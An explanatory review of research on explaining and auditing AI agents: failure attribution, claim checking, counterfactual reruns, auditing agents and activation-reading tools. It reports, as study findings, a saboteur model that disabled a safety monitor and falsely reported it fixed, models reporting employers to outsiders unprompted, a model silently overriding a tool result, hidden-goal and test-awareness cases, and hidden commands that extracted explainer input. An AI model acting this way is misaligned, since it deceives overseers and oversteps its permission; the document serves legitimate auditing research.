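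*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the best published methods name the correct step 52% of the time on the automatically designed teams and 28% of the time on the hand-built system. Rules that don't read the log score much lower. Always naming the first step is correct 16% of the time on the automatically designed teams, and always naming the last step is correct 12% of the time on the hand-built system. The best methods clearly get useful information from the logs, but they are still often wrong.

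An explainer agent may do better if it reads less of the log at a time. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, found that models located the decisive step better when they went through a log in stages, because they struggle to retrieve details from long texts. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a similar gain from a structured method, which raised a model's average accuracy from 25.69% to 34.11% on a different set of failed runs.

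### Some failures have no decisive step

On some customer service traces, Naagarajan and Streif's rule of always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. It did better than every other method they tried, including an AI judge that read the traces.

Most of these agents failed by giving up, for example by handing the customer to a human when they could still have finished the job. No single step ruined these runs, so the labels marked the point where the agent gave up. The rule did well because that point is usually near the end. Only 66 of the 596 replayed failures had a step after which the agent could no longer reach the goal, and on failures of that kind the rule did little better than chance.

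An explainer faces the same difficulty when the refund agent fails to offer store credit. There may be no single answer to where the agent went wrong, but an explainer that has to name a step will name one anyway. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with a benchmark that allows for several perspectives on a failure instead of a single correct label.

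It can even be hard to tell from a transcript whether a run failed. Naagarajan and Streif asked a Mistral model to judge the customer service runs, and it called 99% of them failures. Its confidence in those verdicts separated failures from successes no better than chance. Success depended on whether the agent had made the right changes in the shop's or airline's database, and a successful run could end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one.

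### Checking each claim at its source

Sauron can examine that kind of evidence because it reads the trace together with the final state of the files and databases the agent worked on. One model investigates and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. Software checks exact claims, such as a stored value of $20,000. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model call receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning can't influence the check. Sauron accepts a verdict only if the verified claims support it.

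Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs by a personal assistant agent, using 2,586 criteria that people had marked as met or unmet. Sauron's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96. It disagreed with the human labels on 65 criteria, and 62 of those disagreements were about how to read the criterion rather than what the evidence showed.

They also planted faults in other runs. Sauron detected 97% of them and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. An AI judge that received the full trace but didn't follow Sauron's procedure detected 84% and raised false alarms on 13%. The judge did especially badly on faults where the agent's claims conflicted with the final state, flagging the clean versions far more often than the faulty ones. The refund agent could create such a conflict by telling a customer that it had issued a refund when the payment system had no record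 of one.

These results look far better than Sauron's scores on TRAIL, but the task was easier because Sauron was given criteria specifying what to check. On TRAIL, it had to work out what had gone wrong, where, and how to categorize it. The tests also came from Scale AI, where most of the researchers work, and a single model, Opus 4.8, produced all the runs.

In a smaller test, switching off claim checking lowered F1 by only 0.03, while removing access to the trace lowered it by 0.15. Checking claims helps, but on these tasks Sauron's access to the right evidence mattered more.

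### The energy-grid explainer described false data fluently

An explainer can also fail when its evidence is false. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, attached explainers to a program that tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. The program, which is not a language model, keeps an explicit numerical estimate of demand, so the researchers could see exactly how far false data had shifted that estimate.

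At each hourly step, an explainer received the program's previous estimate, the new demand reading, the updated estimate, the forecast, the gap between supply and demand, and the chosen action. It then wrote one sentence on why the program chose that action. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Gemini as explainers.

The researchers added 600 megawatts to the demand reading for ten steps in a row. The program's estimate drifted by up to 490 megawatts, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations from those steps included any doubt about the data. At the last step, GPT-4o described the program's action as "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick", even though the uptick was false.

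Those explanations were trace-faithful because they agreed with the records, although the records were wrong. However, the program's estimates were off by about 403 megawatts on average even with good data, so the drift was only slightly larger than its normal error. Each explainer also saw only one step at a time, and a person given the same few numbers might have missed the drift too.

The researchers didn't test larger errors or compare the explainers with a simple detector, such as one that flags unusually large jumps in the readings. If that detector had caught the drift, the explainers' failure to catch it would suggest a real weakness. If the detector had missed it too, the test may just have been too hard.

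In a second test, they gave each model 20 wrong actions to explain. They counted an action as wrong if it moved generation in the opposite direction to the next change in demand and the program's own planner had rated an opposite move as better. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20, and Gemini justified 19. The numbers in these justifications were correct, but the models presented the actions as saving money, smoothing out demand or following the forecast.

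The researchers list several reasons for caution:

- With 20 cases per model, the true rate for GPT-4o could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, so the results don't show which model is worst.
- They didn't record how they chose the 20 cases, and they wrote down their exact definition of a wrong action only after the experiment.
- All the cases came from a period of about eight days.
- They didn't test whether the explanations misled human operators.

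GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus both date from 2024, and newer models may do better. The explainers also lacked the information that showed the actions were wrong. Their input included a forecast, but not how demand would actually change or how the planner had ranked the alternatives. Some of the justifications may have been reasonable given that input, although an explainer could have written that it didn't have enough information to judge whether the action was right.

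The records can also contain instructions to the explainer. Raval and colleagues hid commands in a text field that accompanied the readings and got all three models to reveal information from earlier in their input. Other attacks worked on only some of the models. They treat this as a rough survey because they ran few trials and their table and chart disagree on some results. A refund explainer would face a similar risk because the traces it reads contain messages from customers.

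### Why "why was this done?" is a leading question

The grid explainer's instructions were to explain why the agent chose its action and to concentrate on the practical implications for the grid, not the maths. The second instruction discouraged the model from checking the numbers.

Asking why an agent took an action assumes that there was a reason for it. If the action was a mistake, the true answer might be a faulty sensor or a bad rule, but the question leads the explainer to look for reasons that support the action. The explainer can usually find one that fits without deciding whether the action was right.

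Raval and colleagues asked the models to justify an action, and they accept that this makes their figures a poor measure of what the models can do. But they argue that companies write this kind of prompt in practice, so operators would still receive these justifications.

They suggest two alternative prompts. With the first, the explainer must assess whether the state of the grid justifies the action, and flag the action if it doesn't. With the second, it must compare the action with the next-best option. They tested neither, and a prompt that invites criticism might produce false alarms about good decisions. A fair test would include both good and bad actions and count the explainer's mistakes on each.

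At the shop, the usual prompt would be "Explain why the agent refused this refund." A more neutral one would be "Does the policy require a refusal here? What are the reasons for granting the refund?" To answer the second prompt, an explainer would have to state that the policy left the decision to the agent's discretion, a fact the 30-day reason obscures.

### When the explainer has the same blind spots

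An explainer that shares the first agent's misunderstandings will tend to approve its mistakes. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter:

*undetected errors = share of decisions that are wrong × share of those errors the explainer misses*

Suppose the refund agent gets 10% of its decisions wrong. If the explainer misses 20% of those errors, 20 of every 1,000 decisions are wrong and undetected. If it misses 70% because it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, that number rises to 70.

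The shop could easily underestimate the explainer's miss rate. If it tests the explainer on errors that its engineers planted, it might measure a miss rate of 20% and expect 2% of decisions to be undetected errors. But the agent's own errors are the kind that a model tends to make, and a similar model may tend to miss them. Suppose half of them come from blind spots that the two models share. If the explainer misses 70% of those and 20% of the rest, it misses 45% overall, and 4.5% of decisions are undetected errors. The shop should therefore measure the miss rate on real mistakes that people have found in the agent's past decisions.

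A second explainer helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. If each independently missed 20% of errors, the two together would miss 4%, and 0.4% of all decisions would contain an undetected error.

Raval and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between two companies' models as a warning sign, but their own results are not encouraging. None of the three models flagged the false data, so comparing their flags would have raised no alarm. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of 20 wrong actions. If both models judged the same 20 actions, they agreed on the wrong verdict for at least 12 of them (60%).

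Shared blind spots may also have affected the reports in Vineis and colleagues' study, because the same Gemini model ran their two agents and their explainer. Their results can't show how much this mattered. The explainer scored higher on those agents than on the other team's, but the traces also differed in content, and the researchers didn't try an explainer from another company.

Models may also be biased towards their own writing. Sanayei and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. That finding is about models that grade text, but an explainer built on the same model as the refund agent might also give too much weight to the agent's stated reasons.

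Using another company's model would avoid the most direct form of this bias, but that model could still be too lenient. Muse Spark, for example, approved most of the poor narratives that a Gemini model had written. Any explainer that starts from the first agent's account may come to accept it, as METR's analysis agents often did.

Making the explainer quicker to flag problems also produces more false alarms. Naagarajan and Streif set a detector, which reads the agent's internal activity, to flag 10% of successful runs. If 1% of all runs fail, only about 6% of its alerts would point to real failures. Staff who find nothing wrong in about 94 of every 100 alerts may stop reading them carefully.

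The shop might do better to first give the explainer the order record and the policy, but not the customer's message or the agent's reason, and ask what it would decide. If the explainer would grant the refund, a person could look at the case.

In the angry customer's case, this might at least bring the refusal to someone's attention. But the policy leaves the decision open, so two agents could disagree even if neither reacted to her tone. To find out whether her tone mattered, the shop would still need to rerun the case with a polite message.

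## Can an explainer agent learn more by testing the first agent?

An explainer agent that only reads records can find patterns, but it can't always tell what causes them. Suppose it reads a year of the refund agent's traces and finds that the agent refused angry customers twice as often as polite ones. Their tone could be the reason. But customers may write angrily more often when they ask late or for the second time, and the agent might refuse those requests whatever the tone. The explainer can compare customers whose orders look alike, but they may still differ in some way the log omits.

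An experiment avoids this problem because the tester decides which message the agent reads. If the tester changes only the message and keeps the order, policy and tools the same, any difference in refusals comes from the message or from chance. The tester can estimate how much chance would contribute.

### A hundred reruns of one refund

Suppose the explainer reruns the disputed request 50 times with the customer's original message and 50 times with a neutral version. The agent refuses 40 times with the original (80%) and 15 times with the neutral version (30%), a difference of 50 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary if the explainer repeated the whole test, is:

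*SE = √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 50 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.086*

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so it runs from 33 to 67 points. The wording clearly matters, although the size of the effect is uncertain. With only ten runs of each version and the same refusal rates, the interval would run from roughly 12 to 88 points.

The explainer still can't prove that the tone caused this particular refusal, because the agent sometimes refuses the neutral request too. But the neutral wording prevented 25 of the 40 refusals, about 63%, so the tone probably caused this one.

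### What a rerun needs

Each run has to start from the same state. If the shop repeats the test a week later and its software calculates the order's age from today's date, the headphones will be 48 days old instead of 41. The tools also have to give the same results every time. The refund tool needs a stand-in that doesn't send real money, because otherwise the hundred reruns would pay the customer 45 times.

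The alternative message also has to make sense and contain the same facts. If the customer wrote that "these useless headphones" cut out after a week, a neutral version that leaves out the fault changes the facts as well as the tone. The explainer should try several neutral versions, since the agent could be reacting to the length or spelling of one of them.

Some decisions are hard to rerun. If an agent emailed a supplier and the supplier cancelled a contract, the tester would have to guess how the supplier would have answered a different email. If the model's provider has since updated or withdrawn the model, the rerun tests a different agent. Repeating the original request gives a partial check. If the agent refused it the first time but now refuses it only 10% of the time, something has probably changed.

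One cause can also hide the effect of another. Suppose another agent refuses any request that is either angry or from a new account. If an angry customer has a new account, changing only the tone or only the account still leads to a refusal, so a tester who changes one factor at a time would conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination solves this, but ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 50 times would take 51,200 runs.

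### AXIS puts questions to a driving simulator

The shop's engineers tested the tone because they already suspected it. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, present a system called AXIS that lets a language model choose the tests. It explains why simulated vehicles, which planning algorithms control, drove as they did:

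1. AXIS gives the model a description of the scene and a user's question, such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?"
2. The model requests a test. It can remove a vehicle, add one, make one act differently at a chosen time, or ask what one was doing.
3. The simulator runs the changed scene, and the software turns the result into text.
4. The model writes a provisional explanation, then requests another test or stops. It can have up to ten rounds.
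5. The model combines what it has learned into a final explanation.

The design follows a theory of how people choose explanations. When a drunk driver hits a tree, people tend to blame the drinking because, in similar situations they can imagine, drunk drivers crash and sober ones don't. They blame the tree less because a drunk driver might well have crashed without it.

In one scenario, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn right, so vehicle 0 moves left. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrote that vehicle 1 had moved ahead, "creating space". With the simulator, it correctly wrote that vehicle 0 was avoiding vehicle 1 and that vehicle 2 was not the main cause.

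The researchers used ten scenarios with up to five vehicles, and asked up to three questions about each. Claude 3.5 judged the explanations by comparing them with the researchers' own causal account, on a scale from 1 to 5. It also used each explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. In this table, the first figure in each pair is for the model alone and the second is for the same model with AXIS:

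| Model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for every model, but predictions of the next action got worse for three of the five. The samples are also small. The percentages are consistent with 22 questions per model, which would make a rise from 59% to 73% three more correct answers.

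The comparison also favours AXIS because, for each question, the researchers reported the explanation from whichever round the judge scored highest. They had no such choice for the model alone. A real user wouldn't know which round was best. No people rated the explanations, and the judge often marked them down for leaving out exact times and distances that a person might not want.

AXIS did worst in two scenarios where the models didn't run the right test. In both, another vehicle behaved irrationally. The models seemed to assume that everyone drove sensibly, so they never instructed the simulator to make a vehicle act irrationally, and their explanations mostly ignored the odd behaviour. An explainer at the shop could make the same mistake by assuming that the refund agent follows the policy. It would then test changes to the date and the state of the box, but not to the customer's tone.

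### A decision tree that imitates the agent

An explainer can also fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the agent's behaviour and explain the surrogate instead. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a decision tree as the surrogate, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a predicted action. To explain one decision, a language model puts the branch that leads to it into plain English.

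The researchers tested this on agents that search a building, clear rubble and treat victims. Some explored every room before clearing anything. When an agent's move fitted both this strategy and clearing rubble as soon as it was found, GPT-4 recognised the explorers' strategy in 18 of 20 cases if it had the branch. It never did so with only examples of the agent's past moves, or with no examples, because it assumed that agents clear rubble immediately.

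In a study with 29 people, these explanations helped participants predict an agent's next move about as well as a human expert's explanations did. But a tree can imitate an agent's decisions without using the same reasons. If nearly all the angry customers in the shop's records had also asked late, a tree could predict the refusals from the date alone. Rerunning one of those requests with a neutral message would show whether the agent was responding to the date or the tone. The tree also needs structured inputs, so it could use tone only if somebody had thought to label each message as angry or polite.

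Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations may not represent the agent's actual decision process. They argue that an explanation can still be useful, just as a rough idea of what a pet wants helps its owner predict what it will do. This defence is reasonable if the shop wants to forecast how many refunds it will pay, but not if a customer asks why the agent refused her refund.

### Auditing agents search for a planted goal

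AXIS explains a particular action that someone asks about, while an auditing agent looks for a model's hidden tendencies by interviewing it and putting it in invented situations. Researchers usually test auditing agents by planting a tendency in a model and checking whether the agent finds it, much as they plant hints to test a model's stated reasons.

One such model comes from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The model's hidden goal is to do whatever it believes reward models score highly, including things its training never rewarded. Bricken, Wang and colleagues used it to test an "investigator" agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). In one run, the investigator guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning it.

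A single investigator found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and it often failed because it stuck with an early idea. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this model while developing the investigator, so the rate could be lower on a new model. The investigator relied on tools for searching the model's training data and reading its internal activity, and few companies that buy an agent would have either.

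Bricken and colleagues tested two other agents. One builds a test for a behaviour a researcher names, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The other searches for anything worrying by holding hundreds of conversations. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but also produced many potentially concerning transcripts that a person had to review.

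### Petri simulates the situation

In October 2025, Anthropic released *Petri*, a tool that lets other researchers run this kind of audit. A person writes a short description of a situation to test. An auditor model then plays the users and the tools, and can roll the conversation back to try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 measures, such as deceiving the user. Anthropic released 111 situation descriptions and used them to test 14 models.

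These models had no planted behaviours, so the results don't include a success rate. People have to read the transcripts that the judge scores highest and decide whether the behaviour is real. The judge sometimes flags harmless behaviour and misses subtle problems. Judges can also be biased. GPT-5 rated itself and two other OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did.

Petri is more useful for explaining behaviour when researchers follow up with controlled tests. Anthropic noticed that models sometimes reported their fictional employers' wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. After reading transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, the researchers identified four possible causes and varied them in tests of several models.

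Models were much more likely to report when the company's leaders were involved, and when the models were acting independently rather than assisting a user. Suspicious remarks such as "The FDA cannot find out about this" had a measurable effect on only two models. Removing the wrongdoing made reports less common but didn't stop them. Some models tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the documents described the dumping as safe. A model that gave "public safety" as its reason in that case would have cited a risk that didn't exist.

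### Models that suspect a test

A simulated situation shows how a model behaves in real use only if the model treats it as real. Petri's early transcripts contained many clues that the situations were simulated. Some messages had dates that were too old for the model reading them, and the auditor, while pretending to be human, used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a second model that makes the auditor rewrite anything implausible, and also revised the descriptions. Together, these changes led to a median 47.3% drop in how often Claude models remarked that they were in a test. The measure counts only suspicions that a model puts into words, so Anthropic doesn't know how far unspoken suspicion fell.

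To make its tests more realistic, Anthropic made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, but some models then missed or ignored them. If a model doesn't notice an opportunity, the auditor can't tell whether it would have taken it.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor instructions, tools and code from real use. The audits' realism score, which measures how hard they are to tell from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models cheated on coding tasks at about the same rate. This suggests that the less realistic audits had not greatly distorted the rate of cheating, although even the improved audits were far from perfectly realistic. Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish, which runs a model with its real instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian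 Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI developer.

The shop has an advantage here because it can replay real requests through the agent's normal software and change only the message. It would still have to take care with the stand-in for the refund tool, since a name like "refund_test" could reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

### Three saboteurs and two harmless models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit on five versions of Claude, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it. When one saboteur had to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, it disabled the lists of warning signs the monitor looked for and reported that the monitor was fixed.

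An internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. A human auditor who didn't know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to identify them, and got all five right. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The harmless models raised some false alarms, including a misleading report one wrote while acting as a monitor.

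Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the software combined thousands of summaries, because all five models often behaved erratically. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

### AuditBench has 56 models with known secrets

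One planted goal or three saboteurs are too few cases to show how well auditing works in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses copies of a Llama model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on documents that describe it and others on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in all.

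An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its secret. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The rate rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which has another model write varied text openings for the questioned model to continue.

This way of scoring ignores false findings. An investigator that makes one correct guess and nine wrong ones gets full credit, but a company would have to check all ten. Some tools also created false leads. When the researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, it often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. With summaries from the first version of Petri, the success rate fell only slightly, to 30.9%, partly because investigators chased problems from the summaries instead of exploring for themselves.

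One planted behaviour resembles the refund agent's. The model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through conversation, because it had no reason to mention Anthropic. When another tool made the model write messages as if it were the user, some of those imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models trained less strongly against confessing.

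### Would an auditor find a tendency that nobody planted?

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely in training. In their tests, the investigator's success also depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned the same 14 behaviours from conversations and had the stronger training. Neither figure is therefore a good estimate for a behaviour that arose in ordinary training.

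The refund agent's reaction to angry customers might, however, be easier to provoke than a planted secret, even if the agent could never describe it. AuditBench's models had extra training to keep their secrets, whereas nobody trained the refund agent to hide its reaction.

Auditing agents have found some behaviours that nobody planted. Bricken and colleagues report that their conversation agent found several in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into what Anthropic calls "spiritual bliss". They couldn't calculate what share of such behaviours it caught, because they had no complete list of them.

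The shop would probably do better to ask an auditor a specific question, such as whether a customer's tone affects refunds, than to ask it to look for anything wrong. Anthropic has found that Petri works best with concrete instructions, because models are poor at inventing realistic situations. For specific questions, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) offers a tool that measures how often and how severely a model shows a behaviour the researcher specifies. The shop could first try its auditor on a copy of the refund agent that has been told to be harsher to rude customers. If the auditor missed the harsher treatment, the shop would have little reason to believe it when it found nothing wrong with the real agent.

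## Can a second model explain the first from its internal activity?

The tests so far change what the refund agent reads and record what it does. They don't show what happens in between, when the model turns the angry message into activations. These may hold information that never appears in the agent's reasoning text or reply. But an activation is only a list of numbers (3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download), so researchers have trained other models to describe activations in words.

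Even a correct description of the refund agent's activations would not establish why it refused. The agent has to register the customer's anger to understand her message, so its activations would probably represent that anger whether or not it affected the refusal. The shop would also usually have to run the model itself to read the activations.

### Activation oracles answer questions

An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. Developers train it on questions whose answers they already know, usually because they chose the text that produced the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reproduces a training example in which a user asks for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The oracle receives activations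 from the conversation but not the text, and learns to answer a question about how the assistant engages the user.

The oracle's prompt contains placeholders followed by the question. As Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, explain, software adds one of the other model's activations at each placeholder:

*r′ = r + s × ‖r‖ × (h ÷ ‖h‖)*

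Here *h* is the other model's activation, *r* is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, *‖r‖* is the length of *r*, and *s* sets the strength and is normally 1. The formula keeps the direction of *h* but rescales *h* to a length the oracle can handle. Karvonen and colleagues, who named activation oracles in 2025, trained theirs on about a million examples.

Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. Each oracle had to name the word from the activations alone. There were 20 possible words, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. The oracles were right 22% to 43% of the time when they wrote their most likely answer freely, and 53% to 65% when software scored all 20 words and picked the most probable. In most of the wrong free answers, the oracles named none of the 20 words and wrote something generic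 instead, such as "secret" or "password".

An oracle that is wrong this often would be more useful if its confidence showed which answers to believe. The scores below give the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence is worthless:

| Model under inspection | Confidence the oracle wrote | Agreement across 20 answers | Probability among the 20 known words |
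|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

When the researchers asked the oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the oracles nearly always wrote a high number, and one wrote "100" almost every time. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how many answers agreed worked much better. In two samples from a model hiding the word "blue", the oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right and a wrong answer, but agreement was 75% for the right one and 10% for the wrong one.

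Agreement measures consistency, so it wouldn't expose a mistake that the oracle makes every time. The last column is the most reliable, but it requires a list of possible answers. The shop could list the purchase date, the opened box and the customer's tone as possible reasons for a refusal, but if nobody thought to include tone, the oracle couldn't choose it.

Open questions are harder. Torrielli and colleagues cite earlier work in which about half of an oracle's free-form answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. They also warn that an oracle can build a false answer around what the question suggests. If the shop asked, "Did the customer's tone annoy the agent?", the oracle could answer yes because the question made it sound likely.

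### Turning an activation into text and back

In May 2026, Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. An autoencoder is a pair of networks in which one compresses its input and the other restores it. Here, the compressed version is a passage of English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the method uses this design because nobody can directly check whether a description of an activation is right, but a second model can try to rebuild the activation from it.

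The method uses three copies of the same model:

1. The target model stays as it is. Software records its activation, *h*, at one layer and one token (a word or part of a word).
2. The verbalizer receives *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate of the activation, *ĥ*.

Training tries to minimise the loss, which is the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

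*L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²*

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). If *L₀* is the loss from always guessing the average activation, then:

*FVE = 1 − L ÷ L₀*

For example, if guessing the average gives a loss of 0.80 and the autoencoder's loss is 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24 ÷ 0.80 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

The verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and at first writes nonsense, so Anthropic begins with a "warm start". Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

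Reinforcement learning then improves the descriptions. Each description receives the reward *−‖h − ĥ‖²*, which is higher when the reconstructor's output *ĥ* is closer to the original activation *h*. The reconstructor trains at the same time, by ordinary regression, to reduce the same error. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. The autoencoders that Anthropic trained for three Claude models reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6 to 0.8.

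This reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The two models could in principle develop a private code that looks like normal English. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so it was mostly relying on the ordinary meaning of the text.

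### The tool returned 492, but the model answered 491

Anthropic used the method while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Automated audits had found that the model sometimes ignored a tool's result when the result was wrong or surprising. In one case, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model had been told that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, but also that it should report results accurately. It answered 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned 492.

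A trace would show the mismatch but not its cause. The model might have misread the result, favored its own arithmetic over it, or set out to deceive the user. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 before it called the tool and later returned to that answer. They also referred to deception and to an incorrect result, but only at the token where the model wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive.

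They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each part of a model's internal activity contributes to a given output. The graph showed activity linked to numbers ending in 91 while the model was still reading the problem. The model's answer drew on both this early result and the tool's 492, but more on the early result.

The graph therefore supports the first part of the explanation, that an answer computed earlier overrode the tool's result. It provides no evidence about whether the model planned to deceive. That part of the explanation depends only on the descriptions and on the assumption that any such plan would have appeared in them.

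### Editing an explanation to change the behaviour

An autoencoder can also help test whether a description is related to the model's output. Researchers edit the description, rebuild an activation from both the original and the edited version, and shift the target model's activations in the direction of the difference between the two.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyme. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". Descriptions of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". If *Δ* is the rebuilt activation for the edited text minus the one for the original text, they replaced the model's activation, *h*, with:

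*h + α × ‖h‖ × (Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖)*

When *α*, the strength of the push, was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers entirely replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme.

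The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the push could have just made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward, the model gave odd numbers more often. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

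Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief that influenced the model's choice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) offers a weaker reading, in which the push may have worked like an added instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. The experiment would then show that the activation affects the choice, but not that "belief" is the right word for what it contains.

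The shop could test the refund agent the same way, by changing "hostile customer" to "polite customer" in a description and checking whether the agent refuses less often. Rerunning the request with a polite message is simpler and doesn't depend on the reconstructor, which may change more than the tone.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

When Anthropic made Petri's simulated situations more realistic, it could count only the times that models said they suspected a simulation. An autoencoder might also reveal suspicions that models don't state.

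In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and in one transcript its reasoning never mentioned that it might be in a test. But a description of its activations read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and described the activation at each one. A second model judged whether each description referred to a test. If any of the 50 did, the researchers counted the transcript as showing awareness of being tested. They found this awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems.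 Anthropic reports under 1% for ordinary conversations with Claude.

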